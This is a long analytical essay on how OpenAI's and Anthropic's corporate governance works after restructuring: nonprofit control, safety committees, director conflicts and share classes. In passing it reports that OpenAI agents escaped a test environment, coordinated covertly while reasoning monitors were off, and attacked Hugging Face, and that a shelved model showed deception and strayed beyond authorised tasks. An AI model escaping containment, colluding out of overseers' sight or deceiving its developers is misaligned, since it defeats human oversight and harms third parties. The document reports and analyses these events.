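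Some protection would remain if the nonprofit gave up its power to choose directors. Doing so would surely count as a change of control, which requires 21 days' notice, although the memorandum doesn't define the term. The mission-only rule would also still apply, because it is in the PBC's charter and isn't conditional on Class N. But without the nonprofit's approval right, the PBC's board and shareholders could amend the charter to delete that rule.

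The nonprofit's directors would still have a duty to further the mission, and an attorney general could sue if they gave up control for too little. A generous offer would be a harder case. If a buyer paid $200 billion for the Class N shares, the directors could argue that the money would do more for humanity than their votes had. A court would then have to compare a very large charitable fund with control whose value nobody knows.

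**The company merges.** The drafting is much better here because the memorandum covers harmful changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". The nonprofit therefore keeps its say even though Delaware's merger statute gives a class of shares no vote of its own. The separate approval right over a "Deemed Liquidation Event" would probably cover most sales of the whole company, because in venture financing the term usually includes a merger in which the old shareholders lose their majority. The exact definition is in other documents.

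The nonprofit's approval rights leave two gaps. The PBC can issue Class B shares to pay for an acquisition without the nonprofit's approval, although the memorandum does not explain what voting rights those shares carry. The approval rights also do not cover the loss of staff. If OpenAI's researchers left together for Microsoft, as they threatened to in 2023 and as most of Inflection's did in 2024, the nonprofit would still control the PBC, but little of value would remain in it.

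Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the nonprofit can sell its ordinary shares, a 26% stake, at any time and still choose the board through its Class N shares. She warns that investors could end up in a company whose controller does not share their losses. The sale would not obviously trigger the 21-day notice, since the nonprofit would keep the power to appoint directors.

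Selling its stake would have mixed effects on the nonprofit's mission. The nonprofit would lose the votes it can cast against the removal of directors. The other shareholders could then remove directors with two-thirds of all votes, instead of nine-tenths of the votes not held by the nonprofit, and they could do so without Microsoft. But the nonprofit would also have less reason to want fast growth. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public. Selling both the shares and the warrant would remove that incentive, though the nonprofit would then have to support itself on the proceeds.

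**Most directors sit on both boards.** When the deal closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the PBC. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". Within a year of closing, a second director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The directors who vote for the PBC to sell a major asset therefore also decide, as directors of the nonprofit, whether to approve the sale.

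Directors who serve on both boards have a legal duty to serve the mission at the nonprofit, but at the PBC they must usually balance it against shareholders' interests. Keeping these duties separate takes unusual discipline. The memorandum requires annual training for these directors, but the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The requirement that most PBC directors be independent is also weak, because the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that a watchdog project had found potential conflicts for three directors whom OpenAI calls independent, because each runs a business that buys from OpenAI or could benefit from its growth.

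Not For Private Gain concludes that if the shared directors are mainly loyal to the PBC, the power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless". The power would then mostly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Todor Markov, a former employee quoted in Obsolete, is less pessimistic because the directors' duty to the mission gives the attorneys general a way to intervene. He is right about the law, but the attorneys general would need to show that directors had neglected the mission, and a board that approves its own plans can easily record good reasons for them.

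### Better than the first plan, weaker than the old structure

Supporters mainly compare the outcome with OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have had no special role in safety or in choosing directors, and the attorneys general would have had little say over the business. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had secured concessions under which "safety will be prioritized". In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Senator Chris Coons welcomed a deal that kept a nonprofit in charge while leaving the company room to compete. Even Not For Private Gain calls the terms "a substantial improvement" on the first plan.

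Supporters also value having the safety committee's powers in writing. Before the deal, the committee's authority rested on a board resolution, which the board could have changed without telling anyone. The two states can now cite the commitments in court and ask about them at regular meetings. Not For Private Gain accepts that this could lead the attorneys general to supervise more actively than before, even though the nonprofit they supervise now has fewer powers.

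Critics compare the terms with the rights the nonprofit already had. Between 2019 and 2025, it managed the business, and the mission came before profit in every decision. It was also entitled to govern AGI, which Microsoft's licence excluded. The restructuring ended all of this, except that the mission still comes first on safety and security. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verification of AGI, whichever comes first.

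The nonprofit's financial position is harder to judge because it depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Its stake in the old company was reportedly about 2%, but it also had a right to all profits above the caps. Suppose those caps had limited everyone else to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received very little under the old terms, but a 26% stake would bring it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received at least $9 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion under the new ones, plus any gain from the warrant. Leaving out the 2% stake and the warrant, the old and new terms would be worth the same to the nonprofit at a total payout of about $1.35 trillion.

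The actual break-even point is unknown because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps or the full terms of the warrant. But the restructuring leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well and worse off if it becomes the most valuable company in history, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

OpenAI's best defence is that the old rights would have been worth little if the company had run out of money. Luigi Zingales, an economist quoted in Obsolete, doubts that capping returns at 100 times an investment deters investors much. Some investors did make their money conditional on a new structure, which suggests that the cap mattered to them. But this shows only that they wanted better terms, and they might have accepted a higher cap or a simpler form of share while the nonprofit kept managing the business.

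It is fairer to compare the restructuring with the old structure than with the December 2024 plan, which the nonprofit was never obliged to carry out and the attorneys general might have blocked. Compared with the old structure, the restructuring weakened external oversight, though by less than the old documents alone would suggest. In 2023 the nonprofit had full legal control, but its dismissal of the chief executive was reversed within a week. A narrower power to stop a particular model might be easier to use, since it does not require the staff to accept a new leader.

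## How OpenAI's nonprofit control has worked since October 2025

The nonprofit's safety committee can hold back models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more data had also delayed other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain treats the testimony as limited evidence that the nonprofit is doing its job.

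The dates of the two delays are not public, which weakens the evidence further. The committee has existed since May 2024, and eight months before the recapitalisation, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's authority to delay a release. One or both delays could therefore have happened while the nonprofit still managed the whole business.

The October 2025 memorandum with California put the committee's power to halt a release in writing, but it did much less to ensure that the committee could use that power. Its ability to do so depends on having time to study a decision, staff to do the work, information that arrives early enough, and independence from the people whose plans a halt would disrupt.

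### The shelved release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that Astra showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

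The public account does not establish who decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI's usual procedure suggests that management did. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. There is no public sign that the Safety and Security Committee asked for the delay. The two delays Kolter testified about cannot include this one, because he testified four months earlier.

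The decision still counts in OpenAI's favour, because shelving a flagship model is expensive, especially for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. The committee may have influenced the decision without voting on it, if managers expected it to reject the model. But an ordinary company might have shelved the model too, since customers do not want software that deceives them. The committee's September minutes would show whether it had any part in the decision.

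OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

### Who does the committee's work?

The committee's members are all part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the recapitalisation, and still had no chief executive in September.

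Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, did not seem to regard this as a gap. When asked about staff for safety research, he testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit does not need to do safety research, but "grantmaking organization" is still an odd description of a body whose committee can stop the PBC from releasing a model.

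The committee may have help beyond the nonprofit's own staff, because the nonprofit can borrow the PBC's employees. Borrowed researchers would know the models well, but their careers would depend on the company's managers. The nonprofit could afford to hire its own specialists. In March it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion in the following year, and an office of 50 specialists costing $1 million each would take at most 5% of that.

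Campaigners have claimed that the lack of staff might breach the agreement, but this is not clear. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that campaigners published in October 2026 to mark the agreement's first year, states that the memorandum requires the nonprofit "to properly staff and resource" the committee. Those campaigners had already complained to California's attorney general about the shared boards, so this is an interested party's account.

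The California Attorney General's memorandum does not contain that duty. The nearest clause obliges the PBC to provide the personnel and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires for its mission. The PBC would break this promise by refusing a reasonable request, but not if the nonprofit never asked for help. The scorecard cites Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement, but that statement lists a well-resourced committee as a sign of good faith to look for, not as an obligation.

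A better argument relies on the clause on directors' duties, which requires the nonprofit's directors to act with care and further the mission. Directors who have power over dangerous models but never equip themselves to use it might be failing in that duty. An attorney general would have to show what the committee lacked and how this affected its decisions, and none of that is public.

### Nine directors on both boards

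The memorandum gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who did not serve on the PBC's board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano and Kolter are the only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors who do not sit on both boards.

The scorecard rates OpenAI's board governance as meeting the minimum requirements "but not the intent". The first part is right, though the memorandum's wording leaves some room for doubt. It calls for at least one "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant someone who was already a director in October 2025, adding a new director was not enough, and one of the shared directors should have left the PBC's board. But the word could equally mean anyone who is a director at the end of the year,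 and Not For Private Gain had always expected a new appointment.

The second half is harder to support from the text. The memorandum requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards, so the two states clearly expected many directors to do so. The scorecard also says that OpenAI acted "at the last minute", which is unfair because OpenAI made the appointment seven weeks early. OpenAI also went slightly further than it had to. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer, a right the memorandum guarantees only to the committee's chair.

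Christiano's appointment probably did more for the nonprofit's expertise than for its independence. Two directors on a board of eleven can raise awkward questions but cannot win a vote on their own. In July the nonprofit had also added two banking executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that OpenAI's website profiles as customers. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement offers stronger protection than OpenAI's earlier plan. But she says of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

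Some directors also have money in companies that deal with OpenAI. The scorecard draws on documents from the Musk trial to list several examples:

- **Cerebras.** OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with this company about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in it.
- **Helion Energy.** Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion, and OpenAI has been discussing buying power from the company.
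- **Sierra.** Taylor is its chief executive, and it is an OpenAI business partner.

The scorecard estimates that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in total in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It calls this "a pattern of self-dealing", which is a stronger claim than its facts support. A director who owns part of a supplier has a conflict of interest, but the deal may still be fair if directors without a stake approved it after learning about the conflict. Board minutes showing who voted on the Cerebras contract would help settle whether that deal was fair.

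The memorandum does not forbid such holdings, but it requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of directors whom the PBC's board considers independent. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy. It also has not publicly confirmed that it has set up the three committees of independent directors it promised, which cover audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. These gaps matter more than any one director's investments, and they make it impossible for outsiders to check compliance.

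### Did OpenAI remove safety from its mission?

The scorecard also says OpenAI "quietly dropped" safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. It relies on Gioino (2026), who reported in *Fortune* that the company had removed all safety language from its mission statement.

The text comes from the nonprofit's annual tax return, which asks for a brief description of the organisation's mission or main activities. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected the answers for 2016 to 2024 and notes that the tax authority can use them to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. The 2023 return described a mission to build AI that safely benefits humanity, without being constrained by a need to make money. The 2024 return omits both "safely" and the phrase about money, and gives the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

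The memorandum covers the mission statement in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the one in its tax form. It provides that the mission "as currently codified" in the certificate will stay the same, and that the PBC's mission will be identical. The certificate already had the shorter wording about AGI benefiting all of humanity when campaigners quoted it in April 2025, six months before the recapitalisation. OpenAI therefore seems to have brought the tax form into line with the certificate. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the restructuring, rates OpenAI compliant on this clause.

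The new wording may still reflect how OpenAI sees itself, and the omission of the phrase about money is arguably better evidence of this than the omission of "safely". On matters other than safety and security, the PBC's directors must now weigh shareholders' financial interests, so the old phrase would no longer be accurate.

### The safety teams below the board

A board committee learns about risks mainly from the people who test the models. The memorandum covers the committee's authority, but it does not require OpenAI to keep any particular safety team or to tell the states when it closes one. Managers can therefore change what information the committee receives without changing its powers.

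The scorecard lists four safety-focused teams that OpenAI has dissolved since 2024. Press reports from the time give the reasons for the first three closures. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers the fourth, which OpenAI disputes.

| Team and its work | When it closed | OpenAI's stated reason | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment: controlling AI systems more capable than people | May 2024, after both its leaders resigned | To integrate the work more deeply across research | Other research teams |
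| AGI Readiness: advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left | No detailed public explanation | Other teams, with economic research going to the chief economist |
| Mission Alignment: explaining the mission to staff and the public | February 2026 | Routine reorganisation | Other teams, while its head, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist |
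| Preparedness: assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them | End of July 2026, according to the Financial Times | OpenAI denies closing it; the reported reason was streamlining before a share sale | Separate leaders for different risks, all reporting to Jain |

The scorecard wrongly says that OpenAI has dissolved all four since the restructuring. Two of the closures came a year or more earlier, when the nonprofit still managed the business. The scorecard also says the Preparedness team ended "right before" a serious security incident at the AI company Hugging Face, but the reported closure came weeks after the incident, so the closure can hardly have caused it.

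The two sides dispute whether "disbanded" is the right word for what happened to Preparedness, but they agree that different people now lead work on different risks. OpenAI told Constantin that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, which matches the Financial Times' account. Constantin worries that no single team now has an overview of all the risks, and OpenAI responds that Jain has one.

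Specialists working close to the research may well spot problems sooner than a separate team would. But some dangers span several subjects. The Hugging Face incident, for example, combined hacking skill, unexpected coordination and a failure of monitoring. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Not For Private Gain's summary of the technical reports, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

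The incident is also the best available test of whether information reaches the committee. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Its tools for reading the models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack.

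The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could have demanded safeguards at any point. There is no public information on whether anyone told it about the warning signs. If nobody did, the committee could not have known to use that power. If it knew and did nothing, the problem was its judgement, and more staff might not have helped. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation, which is a sensible role but began after the damage was done.

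OpenAI also now has two sets of written safety rules. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets out when a model is safe enough to release and applies to models used inside the company. In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down", partly because it mostly covers models released to outsiders. OpenAI says in its announcement of the newer document that the older framework remains "the foundation" and goes beyond what the law requires.

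A company's legal promises are normally narrower than its voluntary ones, so the second document does not prove that OpenAI has abandoned the first. But only the second exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. In August the company promised new safeguards and an update to the older framework, and it slowed some of its training in the meantime.

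### Three dismissed researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

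The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

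OpenAI clearly did not forbid all contact with METR, since METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had published their own investigation of the Hugging Face incident on the same day in August that OpenAI published its technical report. But a researcher who is supposed to talk to an evaluator can still send something the company has not agreed to share. On the available evidence, neither account is much stronger than the other. The messages, and the policy that applied when the researchers sent them, would show which is closer to the truth.

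Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may now hesitate before telling an outsider about a problem, especially if they do not know exactly what the three did wrong. The memorandum gives staff no protected way to reach the committee, the evaluators or the attorneys general. OpenAI told California in 2025 that it had set up a whistleblower hotline, but it helps only people who trust the company to handle their complaints fairly.

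Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which will examine the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The published rules cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This arrangement is good evidence that OpenAI did not want to shut METR out.

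The scheme also has more technical depth than DeepMind's health panel had, because the assessors are specialists working on site in a secure environment. But it is a pilot that OpenAI set up for itself, and the memorandum does not oblige the company to continue it. The nonprofit could make the scheme more likely to last by asking the assessors to report to the safety committee as well. This would also give the part-time directors a source of information outside management.

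### Public reports, a planned share sale and investigations

The PBC had not published its first annual report on its mission by early September 2026, and there has been no sign of it since. If the report was due within a year of the recapitalisation, it has been late since 28 October. But the memorandum sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026. That argument would be weak, because OpenAI publishes long technical reports within weeks of an incident.

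Not For Private Gain has asked that the report explain what counts as a "safety and security" decision, when the committee has used its powers, and what resources the committee has. OpenAI could answer the first question by publishing a few paragraphs of its contract with the nonprofit.

OpenAI may have to disclose more when it sells shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, AP (2026) reported. The filing was confidential, which lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, review a draft before investors see it. A company must publish its prospectus before marketing the shares, and a prospectus normally covers the rights of each share class and directors' dealings with the company. Bracy's coalition has asked the SEC to delay the sale until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks.

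A listing would not itself end the nonprofit's control, which rests on its special Class N shares, but it would probably dilute the nonprofit's ordinary shares. If new shares cut its stake from 26% to 20%, the other shareholders would need about 83% of their votes, instead of about 90%, to remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes, which would still be difficult. The more immediate risk is that directors on both boards would see the share price every day, including when the committee was considering a delay.

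Several authorities are investigating OpenAI, though not all of them are looking at its governance. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) describes an inquiry by 42 state attorneys general into matters such as advertising, personal data and the treatment of minors. OpenAI said it was cooperating. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings, and a committee of the House of Representatives has opened its own investigation.

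California's inquiries are the most relevant to the nonprofit. In reply to a public records request from Bracy's coalition, the state's attorney general said he had an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. In September his office announced it was investigating the Hugging Face incident. Neither California nor Delaware has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the 2025 terms. But California supervises the nonprofit as a charity and can ask its directors what the safety committee knew on 27 June, when the responders decided they did not need to stop the test.

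## A trust that elects directors: Anthropic before and after its share sale

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation like OpenAI, but it has no nonprofit parent. A trust chooses most of its directors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its founders a controlling vote on most other matters and created a class of voting stock for its employees. The trust kept its power over the board, but insiders gained new ways to resist the trust.

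In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's founding document directs. Most trusts exist for beneficiaries, such as somebody's children, who can sue if the trustees misuse the property. A purpose trust has a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust shares the company's purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

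A nonprofit parent such as OpenAI's is a corporation and usually has its own money. Anthropic's trust owns one share with no claim on profits, so it has no financial stake that could lead it to favour growth over caution. But it also receives no income from the business and depends on Anthropic for resources.

### The design of 2023

In 2021, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first large funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to redesign it as a trust. Anthropic then announced that the trust would have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its board picked the first five after a year-long search. They would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

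According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees but make the choice themselves. This makes them more independent than DeepMind's health reviewers, because a DeepMind executive had to approve the reviewers' successors.

The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T. At first these shares elected one of Anthropic's five directors. The number was to rise to two and then to a majority of three as time passed or the company raised more money, within four years at the latest. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with simple governance, and that checks become more important as its effects on society grow.

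Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trust cannot stop a model's release. It can only replace directors who refuse to stop one. Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions and left major ones to the board. The board's role in releases is also uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit rule in the 2026 prospectus that leaves release decisions to the board.

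The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions and can ask the company for information and resources. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. But the published descriptions of the 2023 design mention only its rights to receive notice and elect directors. Either the unpublished terms go further, or the article means that the trust can block decisions through the directors it elects.

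### Three ways to change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change to the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the shareholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree to it, but only before the trust gains the power to elect most of the directors.
- A supermajority of shareholders votes for it, without the trustees' consent.

The time limit on the second route makes sense because a trust that chose most of the directors could otherwise expand its own powers with their help. The designers called the third route a "failsafe". They regarded the trust as an experiment and wanted shareholders to be able to correct it if it went wrong. The required supermajority would rise over time, as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

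Anthropic did not announce the thresholds. AI Lab Watch, a blog that monitors AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024. Its post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the charter as giving shareholders two alternative ways to approve a change to the trust's powers.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval group by group | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
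| Approval by all voting shares together | 75% | 85% |

Neither calculation counts Class T or non-voting preferred stock. As the first column shows, bare majorities of three groups were enough until November 2025. This is why AI Lab Watch said Anthropic's talk of large supermajorities was "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter.

The charter also required approval from at least 75% of the board, which meant four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, no amendment could pass without votes from at least two of those three. The trust could therefore have protected its powers by choosing directors who would vote against any attempt to remove those powers.

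This is hard to reconcile with a failsafe that does not need the trustees' consent, so the failsafe is probably in a different document. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined a later version of the charter and found nothing that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. From this, loops concludes that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trust.

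If that is right, the charter protects the Class T share, but the agreement lets shareholders change the trust that holds it. They could dissolve the trust, or perhaps rewrite the rules for choosing trustees, without changing Class T, so anyone who read only the charter would think the trust was safer than it was.

People disagree about whether the failsafe is a flaw. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic has not shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked. But a Harvard paper covered by Fortune (2026) considers Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, mainly because a supermajority of investors can act as a "kill switch" for the controlling body.

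The paper's view is persuasive if the main danger is that a few trustees with no money at stake will run a valuable company badly. AI Lab Watch's objection is stronger if the main danger is investors who want a profitable but reckless release, because they could then remove the trust for doing its job. Investors would struggle to assemble 85% of the votes if hundreds of separate funds held them, but might do so easily if a handful of large investors did.

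### Secrecy and late appointments

AI Lab Watch's main complaint was that Anthropic often cited the trust as evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit, but had not published the trust agreement. Outsiders could not tell how the failsafe worked or who could take the trustees to court. Morley and colleagues mention that the company and some large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the agreement. AI Lab Watch worried that they could use this power to subvert the trust. The arrangement may be harmless, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce its rules, so somebody else has to.

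The trust was also slow to elect directors. It was due to elect the first in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps until May 2024. By then two of the five original trustees had left. One was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The charter entitled the trust to elect a majority of the board from November 2024, but it did not do so until much later.

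Some of these complaints have since been answered. The charter revealed the voting thresholds, and AI Lab Watch found no major problem in it, though the writer warned that a corporate lawyer should check. On 14 April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's announcement that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. The trust reached this majority within the four years Anthropic had promised, but about 17 months after it gained the right to appoint one.

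The trust's majority did not last long. By early October, loops reports, the board had seven seats. The trust chose four of them, but one of those was empty. That left three directors elected by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan) and three elected by other shareholders (Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi). The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so until the trust filled its empty seat, Dario Amodei could decide any vote on which the two groups split.

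A vacancy of a few weeks may do little harm, and the trust could fill it whenever it found a suitable person. But the trust's right to elect four of seven directors gives it a majority only if it uses that right promptly.

In October 2026, four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, Bilanz reported that the terms of the trust agreement were still undisclosed. The prospectus describes the trust's powers over the board, but it is unclear whether the full agreement has since become public.

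### Five kinds of share

Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026 and expected trading to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed on 20 November with 1.127 billion shares sold (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $93.5 billion at that price. Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
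|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds one share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
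| T | The trust, which holds one share | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |

Stokel-Walker reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders' Class F share decides those elections. Class A shares together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote on general matters, however many Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the prospectus warns Class A buyers they will generally be unable to affect any result.

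The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each of the seven holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. They could keep that pledge without losing any of the 50.1%.

Seven Anthropic founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. A majority of its members decides how to vote the share, so any four can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

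Anthropic justifies this by saying the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the company has also long worried about AI falling into authoritarian or malicious hands. Founder control makes it harder for an outsider to take over, but the public then has to trust the founders.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules class Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust is supposed to make the board more independent of management, yet its power to elect directors allowed a senior manager to join a committee that would normally exclude her. The board's safety and risk committee is more reassuring, since the trust had put both its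 members at the time of the filing, Narasimhan and Liddell, on the board.

**The employees' votes.** Class E is the hardest part of the structure to assess. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A committee of the board can reportedly send some of the trust's appointments to an employee vote, which would explain how. According to the summary on the prospectus's cover, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for such an exception but does not confirm it. The summary does not list the matters on which Class E can vote.

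The trust would lose very little power if employees could reject only nominees with a serious conflict of interest. But if the committee could refer any nominee to employees, the trust would be closer to a body that proposes directors for insiders to approve. The effect also depends on who sits on the committee and whether the trust can nominate someone else after employees reject its first choice.

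### Who must agree to change the trust now?

Under Delaware's usual rules for charter amendments, weakening the trust's share requires approval from at least the board (most of which the trust elects), the founders (who hold a majority of the votes by themselves), and the trust (as the only holder of Class T). Public shareholders do not have to agree. The charter may require more, and Stokel-Walker writes that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

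The terms for ending the trust itself are set separately, in the trust agreement. The old thresholds have very likely changed, because they counted votes of Series A and other preferred stock, which normally converts into common stock when a company goes public.

If the failsafe still required 85% of all general votes, Class A holders, including public shareholders, could not reach that threshold without the founders, because they have only 49.9%. The founders, with 50.1%, would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Before the offering, other investors could have reached 85% against the founders' wishes if the founders held less than 15% of the votes.

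On that assumption, the offering protected the trust from investors by making it more dependent on the founders. Amazon and Google also have little chance of using their Class N shares to remove the trust, because those shares normally carry no votes. The shares become Class A only when an unaffiliated party buys them.

### Three disputes under the new rules

Whether the trust can replace a director whom the founders back depends on which seat the director holds. The trust can generally remove a director from one of its own four seats, and the founders' Class F share carries no vote on the removal. The trust has no vote on the three ordinary seats, so the founders can keep a director in one of those.

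Choosing a replacement could be harder. If the reported rule applied, the committee could put the trust's nominee to a vote of the employees, who hold the Class E stock. The founders hold none, but they manage those employees and could campaign against the nominee. Meanwhile the seat might stay empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. If the old tie-breaking rule still applied after the offering, the chief executive would then have the deciding vote, so management would benefit from delay.

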